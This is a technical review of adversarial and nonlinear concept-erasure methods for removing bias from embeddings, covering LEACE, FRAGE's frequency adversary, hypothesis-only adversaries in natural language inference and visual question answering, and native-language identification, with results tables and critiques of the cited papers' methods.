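Recent measurements confirm how narrow the linear guarantee is. He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four vision models, for 85 pairs of attributes. They measured leakage by the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, where probes with a hidden layer scored 0.86 to 0.90. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), linear methods protect only against linear adversaries, and removal with nonlinear adversaries is often incomplete and sometimes unstable, much as Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018.

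An experiment by He and colleagues on chest X-rays partly supports Kumar and colleagues' warning about damage to the task. A chest tube often accompanies a collapsed lung, and erasing information about the tube with LEACE lowered a linear probe's AUROC for the collapsed lung from 0.91 to 0.73. A probe with a hidden layer lost only 0.02, so most of the task information remained, but in a form that linear probes could not use.

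Newer methods get closer to full removal by dropping the trained adversary. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the distributions of the groups after a projection and brings some nonlinear probes close to chance, but the bias becomes hard to recover only as the projection keeps fewer dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistical measure of dependence between embedding and bias that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when the two are independent. It can be computed directly from a batch of examples, so there is no trained adversary that the encoder could learn to fool.

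Akbari and colleagues tested their method on the same corpus of tweets with embeddings from BERT, a pre-trained language model, and reported the most accurate of several nonlinear probes. They compared it with earlier methods, including INLP and an adversarial method. After fine-tuning, the best of these still let the probe predict race with accuracy 13 points above chance for the sentiment task and 12 for the mention task. Their own method reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, with little loss of accuracy on either task when it could use the task labels. When they skewed the data so that race and sentiment were correlated, removing race reduced sentiment accuracy more.

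The success on these tweets does not extend to all other data. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of new probe on embeddings from several removal methods, using five tables of personal records and two chest X-ray tasks. No method made the embeddings fully independent of the group. On the tables, the best results left an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58. On the X-rays, the strongest probe's AUROC fell from 0.98 to between 0.60 and 0.64, so most of the demographic information was gone but a new probe could still find some.

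## Word frequency as a bias target for input embeddings

A program can count word frequency exactly from the training text, whereas the race of a tweet's writer has to be inferred. Frequency is the simplest pseudo-label, a bias target that comes from the data without human annotation. *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018), short for frequency-agnostic word embedding, trained an adversary to predict from a word's vector whether the word is common or rare. It improved results on all ten datasets, while removing race from the tweets had reduced accuracy.

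### Where rare words settle

An input embedding is a row in a table. The model looks up one row for each word it reads, and training adjusts the rows along with the other weights. Gong and colleagues studied one table from word2vec, a program that learns word vectors from the words that occur near each other, and one from a Transformer (the network design behind current language models) that translates English into German. They counted the most frequent 20% of each vocabulary as common and the rest as rare.

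More than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, compared with the 80% expected by chance, since 80% of the vocabulary is rare. Individual cases are better evidence. The nearest neighbours of "Peking" included "multicellular", "epigenetic" and "quickest", while "Beijing" ranked 30,938th. Common words had sensible neighbours, such as "web" and "software" for "internet".

Gong and colleagues attribute the separation to the number of updates. All vectors start close to the origin, and training often moves the vector of a common word but seldom that of a rare one. During training, the vectors of common words moved twice as far on average as those of rare words, which stayed near the origin.

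Yet rare and common words overlap in meaning. More than half of the rare words were nouns, such as the names of companies and cities. Over 30% were related to a common word but belonged to a different part of speech, and about 10% contained a hyphen, which usually joins common words. If the vector of "Peking" is far from that of "Beijing", the rest of the model does not apply what it has learnt about one word to the other. A text classifier may then change its answer when one replaces the other.

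### An adversary for single words

The adversary, which Gong and colleagues call a discriminator, receives one row of the table at a time, without any sentence around it. It outputs q, the probability that the word is rare. The table takes the place of the encoder, and the objective is again T − λA, with λ = 0.1 in every experiment. For the adversary's loss, the paper gives

A = mean of log q over common words + mean of log(1 − q) over rare words

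The separate means keep the rare words, which are four times as numerous, from dominating. But the formula cannot be quite what the researchers intended. The adversary has to minimise A, and it could do so without limit by calling every word common with ever greater certainty. As q approaches 0, the first term falls towards minus infinity and the second approaches 0. The text describes an ordinary classifier, whose loss would be cross-entropy:

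A = −mean of log(1 − q) over common words − mean of log q over rare words

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The program draws a batch of sentences and a batch of words from the vocabulary.
2. With the adversary fixed, it changes the table and the task weights to lower T − λA.
3. With the table fixed, it changes the adversary to lower A.

FRAGE therefore trains the embedding table adversarially without a gradient reversal layer. In the second step, the minus sign in the loss gives each word's vector the same update that an encoder gets under gradient reversal. FRAGE's adversary learns from vectors that have just been updated, whereas training with a reversal layer would compute all updates from the same vectors.

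Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words receive too few updates. FRAGE largely avoids this problem because its adversarial loss, A, is averaged over the vocabulary rather than the text, so the adversary's gradient can update a rare word's vector even when no sentence in the batch contains that word.

The adversary was logistic regression, which has no hidden layer, for language modelling and translation, and a network with one hidden layer for the other tasks. Logistic regression can detect that rare words lie to one side of the common ones, but not that they lie in the middle. If the rare words were all at 0 on a line and the common words were split evenly between −3 and 3, its best output would be 0.5 for every word, and it would send no useful gradient to the embedding table, even though distance from the origin separates the groups perfectly. The explanation that rare words stay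 near the origin while common ones move away describes a pattern of this kind. However, plots of both embedding tables show the groups in different regions, so there was probably also a sideways shift that logistic regression could detect.

Gong and colleagues use plots and lists of neighbours to show that the two groups mix better after training. "Citizens" rose from 11,706th to 7th place among the neighbours of "citizenship", and "accepted" from 21,109th to 26th among those of "accepts". Gong and colleagues did not train a new probe on the finished embedding table, so the amount of leakage is unknown.

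### Gains on ten datasets

The table gives test results with and without the adversary. Word similarity is the rank correlation (times 100) between the model's similarity scores and human ratings. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word, so lower is better. BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and a reference translation.

| Task and dataset | Measure | Baseline | With FRAGE |
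|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, RG65 | correlation | 75.63 | 78.78 |
| Similarity, WordSim-353 | correlation | 66.74 | 69.35 |
| Similarity, Rare Words | correlation | 52.67 | 58.12 |
| Language modelling, Penn Treebank | perplexity | 54.44 | 53.31 |
| Language modelling, WikiText-2 | perplexity | 61.45 | 59.73 |
| Translation, WMT14 English–German | BLEU | 27.30 | 28.36 |
| Translation, IWSLT14 German–English | BLEU | 33.12 | 33.97 |
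| Topics, AG's News | accuracy | 90.47% | 91.73% |
| Sentiment, IMDB | accuracy | 92.41% | 93.07% |
| Topics, 20 Newsgroups | accuracy | 96.49% | 96.93% |

The table gives language-modelling results for the stronger of two recurrent baselines, and the weaker one gained slightly more. A larger Transformer gained 0.71 BLEU on the English–German task, compared with 1.06 for the one in the table. Gong and colleagues took the language-modelling baselines from earlier papers instead of rerunning them, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the language-modelling gains. The consistent gains across four kinds of task are more persuasive than any single result.

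### Why the scores rose

Removing frequency information need not hurt performance when frequency is independent of the task label, and whether a film review is positive has little to do with how rare its words are. But independence only explains why the scores did not fall, so their improvement needs another explanation.

The gain probably occurs because rare words have too few training examples for the model to learn good vectors for them without the adversary. The adversary moves their vectors into the region of the common words, where the rest of the model has had most of its training, and the task loss then determines their positions within that region. The results fit this explanation. The largest improvement in word similarity, 5.45 points, was on the dataset of rare words, and perplexity fell more on WikiText-2 than on Penn Treebank, which contains fewer rare words.

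Two simpler remedies lowered the English–German score from 27.30. Dividing each word's loss by its frequency, which gives rare words more influence, lowered it to 26.04, and weight decay, which shrinks all the vectors, lowered it to 26.76. So neither extra weight on rare words nor plain regularisation explains the gain. A better control would have been an adversary for an arbitrary split of the vocabulary, which would have shown whether it matters that the target is frequency.

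The choice of threshold is a weak point because Gong and colleagues report task scores only for 20%. They also tried 10% and 25%, but only to check that rare words still had poor neighbours. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the size of Penn Treebank's, the top 10%, 20% and 25% would then make up about 76%, 84% and 86% of the running text. Changing the threshold from 10% to 25% would relabel 1,500 words but affect only about a tenth of the text, so the scores may not depend on it much. This is a guess that only new training runs could confirm.

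A two-way split is also a crude summary of frequency. The words ranked 2,000 and 2,001 are almost equally frequent but get opposite labels. The words ranked 1 and 2,000 get the same label, although the first is 2,000 times as frequent. Even if the adversary fails completely on this target, the embedding table can still encode frequency within each group.

Language modelling is a test of the claim that the tasks do not need frequency. Frequency is clearly informative here, because a model without access to the context would do best to give each word a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. Adversarial training still lowered perplexity. One explanation is that the adversary was weak, with a small λ, a two-way label and no hidden layer. Another is that the model can store frequency elsewhere, for instance in a constant that the output layer adds to each word's score. The claim therefore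 has to be narrower for language modelling: the model needs frequency, but the input vectors need not encode it. None of the ten datasets has labels that depend directly on word rarity, as labels for reading difficulty would. On such a task, the two terms of the objective would compete, and FRAGE would probably lower accuracy.

### Item popularity in recommender systems

Recommender systems have a similar imbalance, because a few popular films or products receive most of the clicks. Xu, Shivaswamy and Zhang (2023), in *POSIT*, plotted films by their viewing data and found the rarely watched ones near the origin, as Gong and colleagues had found for rare words. They also use an adversary, but theirs weights each item in the recommender's loss instead of reading popularity from an embedding. It gives the largest weights to items that rarely reach the top of the list for users who want them,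 so the recommender has to improve on those items. The adversary has little capacity, so it gives similar items similar weights and cannot single out a few odd ones.

On three datasets, the recommendations covered more of the catalogue and became more accurate. The best measure of an item's disadvantage was how many users correctly had it among their top recommendations. Frequency is easy to count, but it was only a proxy for this disadvantage, and a measure based on it did worse.

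*CaDRec* (Wang, Fukumoto and colleagues, 2024) uses no adversary and instead turns each item's interaction count directly into a separate popularity vector. During training, the score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings plus a weighted dot product of their popularity vectors. The system drops the popularity term when it makes recommendations. The popularity vectors can account for clicks that come from popularity alone, so the item embeddings don't need to capture that effect.

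### Frequency in language models since 2025

Large language models still organize their input vectors by frequency. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared 339 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. The distances between word vectors matched human ratings of similarity early on, and most measures of grammar in Pythia peaked after about 15% of training. The match with frequency rank kept growing until the end of training.

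They also divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups. Only the top 100 words lost all trace of their random starting vectors. FRAGE would label all 1,000 as common, so its adversary would not detect this difference. Papadimitriou and Prince caution that they cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of grammatical function, because the most frequent words are mostly words like "the" and "of". An adversary that removes frequency may therefore also remove some useful grammatical information.

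In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how far the vector for each token (a word or part of a word) moved from its average position after the early phase of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of token frequency, so common tokens tended to move less than rare ones. In two sizes of EuroBERT, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1. They suggest that EuroBERT's balanced mix of languages and its training on masked words weaken the effect.

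Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) argue in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that the optimiser is part of the cause. Most language models use Adam, which divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. For a token's vector, this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its effective learning rate is about 100 times higher.

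The explanation that rare words stay near the origin because they get few updates fits vectors trained by stochastic gradient descent better than those trained with Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found a correlation of 0.71 to 0.76 between a vector's length and its token's frequency when they used stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't scale updates as Adam does. With Adam, the correlation was between −0.41 and −0.66, so rare tokens tended to have longer vectors. Gong and colleagues trained their translation models with Adam, so their explanation probably applies to word2vec but not to those models.

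Coupled Adam replaces the separate averages with a single one for the whole vocabulary. In models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, it raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.52–0.55 to 0.66–0.67. Vector length also became more strongly correlated with word frequency, at 0.69 to 0.74. Good word vectors can therefore contain a lot of information about frequency. The similarity scores compare only the directions of vectors, so frequency does not harm them if it affects only length. An adversary that removes all frequency information would also remove the harmless information in vector length.

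## Predicting the answer from half of the input: language inference and visual questions

Race and word frequency are separate from the label that the task head predicts. Researchers can also train the adversary on the task label itself, as long as it receives only a part of the input that should not be enough to predict that label. For example, a network that often correctly names the sport in a photograph from the question alone, without seeing the photograph, must be using a spurious cue. This method needs no annotation beyond the task labels, and researchers don't have to know what the cue is.

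### Hypotheses that give away the label

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. For SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, crowd workers received photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

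Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers who wrote the hypotheses repeated certain patterns. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "sleeping", since sleeping rules out most activities. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added an adjective or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged these patterns. Their example paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in the data.

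A simple classifier that received only the hypothesis labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it labeled 52% to 54% correctly, compared with 35% for the most frequent label. Gururangan and colleagues called the test examples that this classifier got wrong "hard" and the others "easy". The best of three leading inference systems labeled 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples correctly and 72.7% of the hard ones.

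Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found similar cues in a medical dataset annotated by physicians rather than hurried crowd workers. Contradictions in that dataset often asserted that the patient was in good health. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that an earlier study by Adam Poliak and colleagues found that, on six of ten datasets, hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most frequent label.

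### From a probability to a reversed gradient

An ordinary inference model learns p(y|P, H), the probability of the label y given the premise P and the hypothesis H. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, begin instead with p(P|H, y), the probability of the premise given the hypothesis and the label. A model cannot maximise this by finding cues in the hypothesis, because the label is already given and it is the premise that has to be predicted. Computing it directly would mean assigning a probability to every possible sentence, so they rewrite it with Bayes' rule:

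log p(P|H, y) = log p(y|P, H) + log p(P|H) − log p(y|H)

The first term on the right is minus the task loss T. The second does not depend on the model's weights, so it can be ignored in training. The third, −log p(y|H), measures how poorly the hypothesis alone predicts the label. An adversary estimates p(y|H) from the hypothesis embedding, which makes this term the adversary's loss A. Maximising the expression therefore means minimising T − A, the objective of gradient reversal with λ = 1. Belinkov and colleagues put a reversal layer between the hypothesis encoder and the adversary and treat its strength as adjustable. The premise encoder receives only the task gradient.

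An encoder can make the same label easy for one head to predict and hard for another when the label depends on how the halves of the input relate. In a toy dataset by Belinkov and colleagues, the premise and the hypothesis are each the letter a or b, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. Knowing one letter leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, while knowing both removes it. The encoder can therefore keep the hypothesis letter without helping the adversary.

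In the toy training data, the letter c followed every entailed hypothesis. An ordinary network learned to detect the c, so it answered "false" every time on test data without it and was right 50% of the time. Adversarial debiasing has two strength settings, the weight of the adversary's loss and the scale of the reversed gradient. Test accuracy stayed at 50% with both at 1 or below and was 100% with both at 2.5 or above.

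The paper's other method estimates p(y|H) without a separate adversary, by averaging p(y|P′, H) over random premises P′. For a fraction of the training pairs, it swaps the premise for one from another pair and keeps the original label. If the task head still predicts that label, the information must come from the hypothesis, so the method reverses the gradient to the hypothesis encoder and blocks the gradient to the premise encoder.

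This variant is less well justified because drawing premises uniformly assumes that premise and hypothesis are unrelated when the label is unknown, but the workers wrote each hypothesis for a particular caption. A neutral hypothesis also often remains neutral when paired with a random premise, and training then penalises the model for a correct answer.

The derivation also contains a mistake. The method averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of taking the logarithm of their average. By Jensen's inequality, which the paper cites, this gives an upper bound on −log p(y|H), but the paper presents it as a lower bound. If the probability of the old label is 0.9 with one random premise and 0.001 with another, −log p(y|H) is 0.8 (in natural logarithms), but the method's estimate is 3.5. Training can therefore raise the estimate by making a few predictions extreme, while the hypothesis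 still reveals the label for many premises.

### Other datasets and hard examples

Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent, a network that encodes the two sentences separately, on SNLI and tested it on twelve other test sets. They chose the strengths separately for each test set, using its own development data. The hypothesis-only adversary improved accuracy on nine of the twelve, mostly by less than two points, and training with random premises improved it on five. The table shows six of the test sets.

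| Test set | No adversary | Hypothesis-only adversary | Random premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR (semantic roles) | 52.5% | 59.0% | 65.4% |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 38.5% | 40.5% | 43.2% |
| SICK | 25.6% | 27.4% | 56.8% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 45.9% | 47.2% | 43.8% |
| ADD-ONE-RTE | 66.2% | 66.2% | 83.5% |
| SNLI, hard examples | 68.0% | 66.3% | 55.6% |

Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set was 84.2% without an adversary. The chosen models lost 1.1 points on average with the adversary and 11.2 with random premises.

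The large gains from random premises are suspect. The model that gained 17 points on ADD-ONE-RTE got only 34.6% of SNLI right, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. ADD-ONE-RTE has two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", so the model's score of 83.5% there probably reflects how often each label occurs.

The adversary's smaller gains fit the theory better. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI did better than always guessing the most frequent label on MultiNLI but on none of the other datasets, so MultiNLI shares some of SNLI's cues. The adversary helped only a little on MultiNLI and helped most on SPR, whose cues differ most from SNLI's.

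The loss on the hard SNLI examples is harder to explain. A hypothesis-only classifier got all of these examples wrong, so a network that relies less on the hypothesis ought to do better on them. When Belinkov and colleagues raised the strengths to between 1.5 and 5, the gain on SICK grew to 11 points, but the loss on the hard examples also grew, from 1.8 points to 4.2. They suggest that the hard examples may still contain cues. If so, the hypothesis-only classifier must have missed these cues and InferSent must have learned them.

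A companion paper by the same team, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019), reports another explanation, suggested by a reviewer, that the hypothesis embedding had lost information in general. The team doubts this because one of the random-premise models answered "contradiction" much less often when the hypothesis contained a give-away word. But their figures for the hypothesis-only adversary support the reviewer. Among the ten most telling words, the tendency to answer "contradiction" fell for four, rose for three and did not change for three. As with the tweets, a new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis embeddings recovered most of the bias.

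In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested the hypothesis-only adversary on a stricter division of the test examples into easy and hard. They searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur mostly with one label. For example, 94% of the SNLI hypotheses that match "in … bed" are contradictions. A test example is easy if every pattern in its hypothesis points to the correct label and hard if every pattern points to a wrong one. The table gives InferSent's accuracy on SNLI.

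| Training | All examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| No adversary, reweighted examples | 84.1% | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Adversary | 81.6% | 92.5% | 59.9% |
| Adversary, reweighted examples | 82.2% | 86.9% | 63.3% |
| Adversary, adaptive reweighting | 80.9% | 78.2% | 67.3% |

The adversary narrowed the gap between easy and hard examples from 38 points to 33, but almost entirely because performance fell on the easy ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that the adversary disturbs the encoder even when a hypothesis contains no cue. They therefore reweighted the training examples, counting those with one of the patterns five times as much for the adversary and those without any five times as much for the task head. In the adaptive version, the weights rise whenever the gap on the development data is above 15 points and fall otherwise.

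Reweighting alone did better on the hard examples than the adversary alone, and it reduced overall accuracy less. Combining the two did best on the hard examples, so the adversary does help. But the combination needs a list of suspicious phrases, which a partial-input adversary was supposed to make unnecessary. On MultiNLI, whose patterns are weaker, the adversary alone raised accuracy on the hard examples by only 0.3 points, while the adaptive version raised it by 4.4.

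### The number and complexity of adversaries

In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) suspected that a single adversary is too weak for an embedding as large as InferSent's, which has 2,048 dimensions. They attached up to twenty adversaries and averaged their losses, so that adding more does not in itself increase the weight on the reversed gradient. After training, they froze the encoder and trained twenty new linear classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis embedding. The table gives the best classifier's accuracy at each of four embedding sizes. Guessing gives about 34%.

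| Adversaries in training | 256 numbers | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Larger embeddings kept more of the bias and gained more from additional adversaries. The difference between one and five adversaries was statistically significant for every size except 256. A very high λ also made a single adversary more effective, but the task head's accuracy then dropped sharply, which did not happen with twenty adversaries.

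The adversaries in the table were linear. Stacey and colleagues also tried adversaries and probes with hidden layers, with less encouraging results. With an embedding of 512 numbers and five linear adversaries, a linear probe reached 44%, but a probe with hidden layers reached 66%, the same as a linear probe without any adversary. The linear adversaries had apparently made the encoder rearrange the information without removing it, as in the example with two cues. Adversaries with hidden layers lowered the accuracy of the probe with hidden layers only to 60%, and they let the linear probe reach 55%. More complex adversaries are thus worse against simple probes and only somewhat better against complex ones, at least when five are used.

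Models transferred better when more of the linearly readable bias had been removed. Averaged over thirteen test sets, including SNLI itself, accuracy rose by 1.6 points with one adversary and by 2.5 with twenty. Two datasets account for most of the gain, and without them the average gain with twenty adversaries is 0.6 points. On the hard SNLI examples, where Belinkov and colleagues had seen a loss, twenty adversaries gave a small but significant gain of about 1.6 points.

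### Questions about photographs

In visual question answering, a network receives a photograph and a question about it. In the first version of the VQA dataset, "tennis" is the answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "yes" to 87% of those that begin "Do you see a". To expose networks that rely on such frequencies, Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data into VQA-CP ("changing priors"), in which the frequent answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, the answer to about 90% of the training questions that begin "Is there a" is "no", and the test data reverse this pattern.

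In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) attached an adversary with one hidden layer to the question embedding and trained it to predict the answer without the photograph. The reversed gradient changes only the question encoder.

The argument from the toy letters does not hold here, because a question should contain some information about its answer. A question that begins "What color" should be answered with a colour, and it is reasonable to expect a sky to be blue before seeing the picture. An encoder that completely defeated the adversary could not distinguish questions about colours from questions about numbers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw accuracy fall once λ exceeded about 0.2, and by 0.35 the question embedding had lost nearly all the information that distinguishes one answer from another.

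They added a term that rewards the network when the photograph makes the answer more certain. The term equals the entropy of the adversary's prediction minus the entropy of the task head's prediction. If the adversary gives "blue" and "grey" 50% each, its entropy is 1 bit. If the task head, which also sees the photograph, gives "grey" 90% and "blue" 10%, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and the difference is 0.53 bits. Only the question encoder learns from this term, because the other parts could increase it by making every answer more confident.

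In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) applied the adversary without the entropy term to Pythia, a stronger network unrelated to the language models with the same name. The table compares the two studies. SAN, an older network, is one of two that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used. The second version of VQA has weaker cues, because its makers added similar photographs with different answers to the same questions.

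| Network and training | VQA-CP v1 | Ordinary VQA v1 | VQA-CP v2 | Ordinary VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 26.9% | 55.9% | 25.0% | 52.4% |
| SAN, adversary | 28.0% | 52.0% | 27.2% | 52.2% |
| SAN, adversary and entropy term | 43.4% | 52.2% | 33.3% | 52.3% |
| Pythia | 37.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 63.3% |
| Pythia, adversary | 45.7% | 46.3% | 36.3% | 48.8% |
| Pythia, adversary with delayed reversal | 44.1% | 46.7% | 42.3% | 51.9% |

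For SAN, the adversary alone helped little, but combining it with the entropy term helped far more than the sum of their separate gains. On ordinary data, the combination lowered the score by 3.7 points in the first version and by almost nothing in the second. For Pythia, the adversary lowered the score on ordinary data by 11 to 16 points. Grand and Belinkov could not explain why their losses were so much larger, though they suggest the missing entropy term and implementation details as possible reasons. VQA-CP has no separate validation data, and both teams chose their debiasing strengths on the test set, so the gains on VQA-CP are optimistic.

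The adversary also made Pythia's training unstable. Delaying the reversal for 2,000 steps and then increasing its strength over another 4,000 turned a drop in performance into a gain on VQA-CP v2. This schedule did not help on VQA-CP v1, perhaps because the cues there are so strong that the network learns them before the reversal takes effect.

The overall scores combine opposite changes. On the first version of VQA-CP, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 42.6% to 77.6%, while accuracy on questions with more varied, non-numerical answers fell from 42.7% to 27.0%. The network now answered "beach" when asked which animal was in a picture, and it did worse on facts that hardly need a picture, such as the colour of mustard. The other network of Ramakrishnan and colleagues showed the same pattern on the second version, where using both terms raised its overall accuracy by 1.4 points but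 lowered its accuracy on questions with varied answers by more than 10.

Grand and Belinkov take the score of 77.6% as a sign that the network had to some extent learned to answer yes-or-no questions without relying on answer frequencies. But on held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training data, it answered only 65.3% of yes-or-no questions correctly, down from 87.0%. A network that answered from the photograph alone should do about equally well on both sets. The higher score on the reversed data suggests that the network had partly learned to favor answers that were rare in training. Gradient reversal that is too strong can make a network use a cue in the opposite direction like this.

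### What has to be known in advance

A researcher using a partial-input adversary must decide which part of the input is suspect, but need not know what the cue is. The adversary misses cues outside that part. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A network can exploit this overlap, but an adversary that receives only the hypothesis cannot detect it.

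The other half of the input can be biased too. Stance detection is the task of deciding whether a tweet is for or against a given target, such as a politician. In *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022) suspected that the bias was in the tweet, because BERT scored 67.8 without the target and 69.2 with it (an average of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall). But ignoring the tweet and always predicting the most common stance towards each target scored about 67.

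The researcher must also judge how much the suspect part of the input may legitimately reveal about the answer. In language inference with balanced labels, the hypothesis alone should reveal almost nothing, while a visual question may reveal a good deal. Grand and Belinkov suggest reversing the gradient mainly for the first few words of a question, which carry most of the information about answer frequencies, but this requires knowing even more about the cue.

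Finally, the network must embed the suspect part of the input separately. InferSent does this, but BERT and its successors process the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence and mix them from the first layer. Liu and colleagues left such networks to future work.

### Later methods

Pre-training has raised accuracy on the hard examples more than adversarial training did. Without any debiasing, RoBERTa, a pre-trained successor of BERT, correctly classified 75.8% of Liu and colleagues' hard SNLI examples, compared with 67.3% for their best debiased InferSent model. The cues still mattered, since RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy examples.

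Other methods use a biased predictor without removing anything from the embedding. A product of experts multiplies the main model's predictions by those of a hypothesis-only model during training, so the main model learns little from examples that can be answered from the hypothesis alone. In the comparison by Stacey and colleagues, the product of experts gained 4.2 points on the hard SNLI examples, more than twice the gain from twenty adversaries. On SNLI as a whole, however, it lost 3.9 points, while the adversaries gained 0.8.

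Yuan and colleagues applied gradient reversal to the part of the network that captures bias, instead of to the embedding used for the task. This part is a branch that predicts the stance from the tweet alone, and at test time they subtract its contribution from the full prediction. Gradient reversal trains the branch to discard information that helps to tell whether the tweet mentions the target or takes any position on it, so that the subtraction does not remove this useful information from the prediction. On tweets about a target that was not in the training data, BERT scored 28.1, the model with subtraction scored 37.2, and adding gradient reversal raised the score to 40.8. Across all seven test sets, however, adding gradient reversal helped on four and hurt on three.

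Current models that combine images and text still depend on expectations from language. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested such models with questions about medical images, some showing unusual anatomy. The models normally did better on typical images. When they were told that unusual anatomy was likely, given a suggested answer, and instructed to change it only on direct visual evidence, accuracy rose on the unusual images and fell on the typical ones, enough to reverse the gap. The prompt replaced one expectation with another, and the models still did not rely enough on the image to correct it.

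## Word-label statistics as a bias target in native-language identification

A partial-input adversary works only if the cue sits in a part of the input that the network embeds separately, but the cue is often scattered through the whole text. For this case, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, trained against a pseudo-label computed from the words associated with each task label. (This is Sachin Kumar, not the Kumar who studied probes with Tan and Sharma.) Gradient reversal with this target left the classifier close to chance, while a slower training procedure with the same target did not.

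Native-language identification is the task of identifying a writer's first language from a text in English. A first language leaves traces in word order, articles, prepositions and spelling mistakes. Teachers can use these traces to give feedback, and forensic linguists to narrow down who wrote a text. But people also write about where they come from, so a network can learn to attribute texts that mention Sweden to Swedes, even when a Pole wrote them.

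### Country names in Reddit posts

Kumar and colleagues collected English Reddit posts by native speakers of ten languages, with equal numbers for each language and about 260,000 posts for training. The training posts and in-distribution test posts came from forums about Europe, and the out-of-distribution test posts came from unrelated forums. An LSTM without an adversary correctly classified 52.5% of the in-distribution test posts and 25.7% of the out-of-distribution ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

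They then listed the words most strongly associated with each language. The list for Finnish includes "helsinki", "sauna" and "nokia", and nearly all the other lists consist of places, peoples and politicians. When they replaced the top 20 words for each language with a placeholder in the test posts, accuracy fell to 32.8% in-distribution and 21.0% out-of-distribution. A network also trained on masked posts scored higher on the masked in-distribution test, at 38.7%. Either it had learned other cues that the first network did not use, or the unfamiliar placeholder had lowered the first network's accuracy.

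Masking removes only the words on the list, so other cues can still mislead a model. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, added misleading sign-offs to learners' essays and told large language models to ignore them. A name and address from the wrong country lowered the F1 score of Llama-3.3-70B from 96.5 to 24.6. Masking all names and places brought it back to 95.6. But when the sign-off was a national stereotype, such as a remark about drinking espresso at the bar, the score with masking was only 28.3.

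### From word counts to a pseudo-label

The word frequencies used in FRAGE ignore the task label. Kumar and colleagues instead score how strongly each word goes with each label, using a method that Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed for the study of political conflict. For a word w and a class y, let c be the number of times w occurs in the texts of that class and n the total number of words in them. Let c′ and n′ be the same counts for all other texts. The log-odds score is

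lo(w, y) = log[(c + α) / (n + α₀ − c − α)] − log[(c′ + α) / (n′ + α₀ − c′ − α)]

Each fraction gives the odds of drawing w at random from the texts. The Dirichlet prior gives the word a prior count α, and α₀ is the sum of the prior counts over the vocabulary. Without the prior, a word that occurs once in Swedish writers' texts and nowhere else would have an infinite score.

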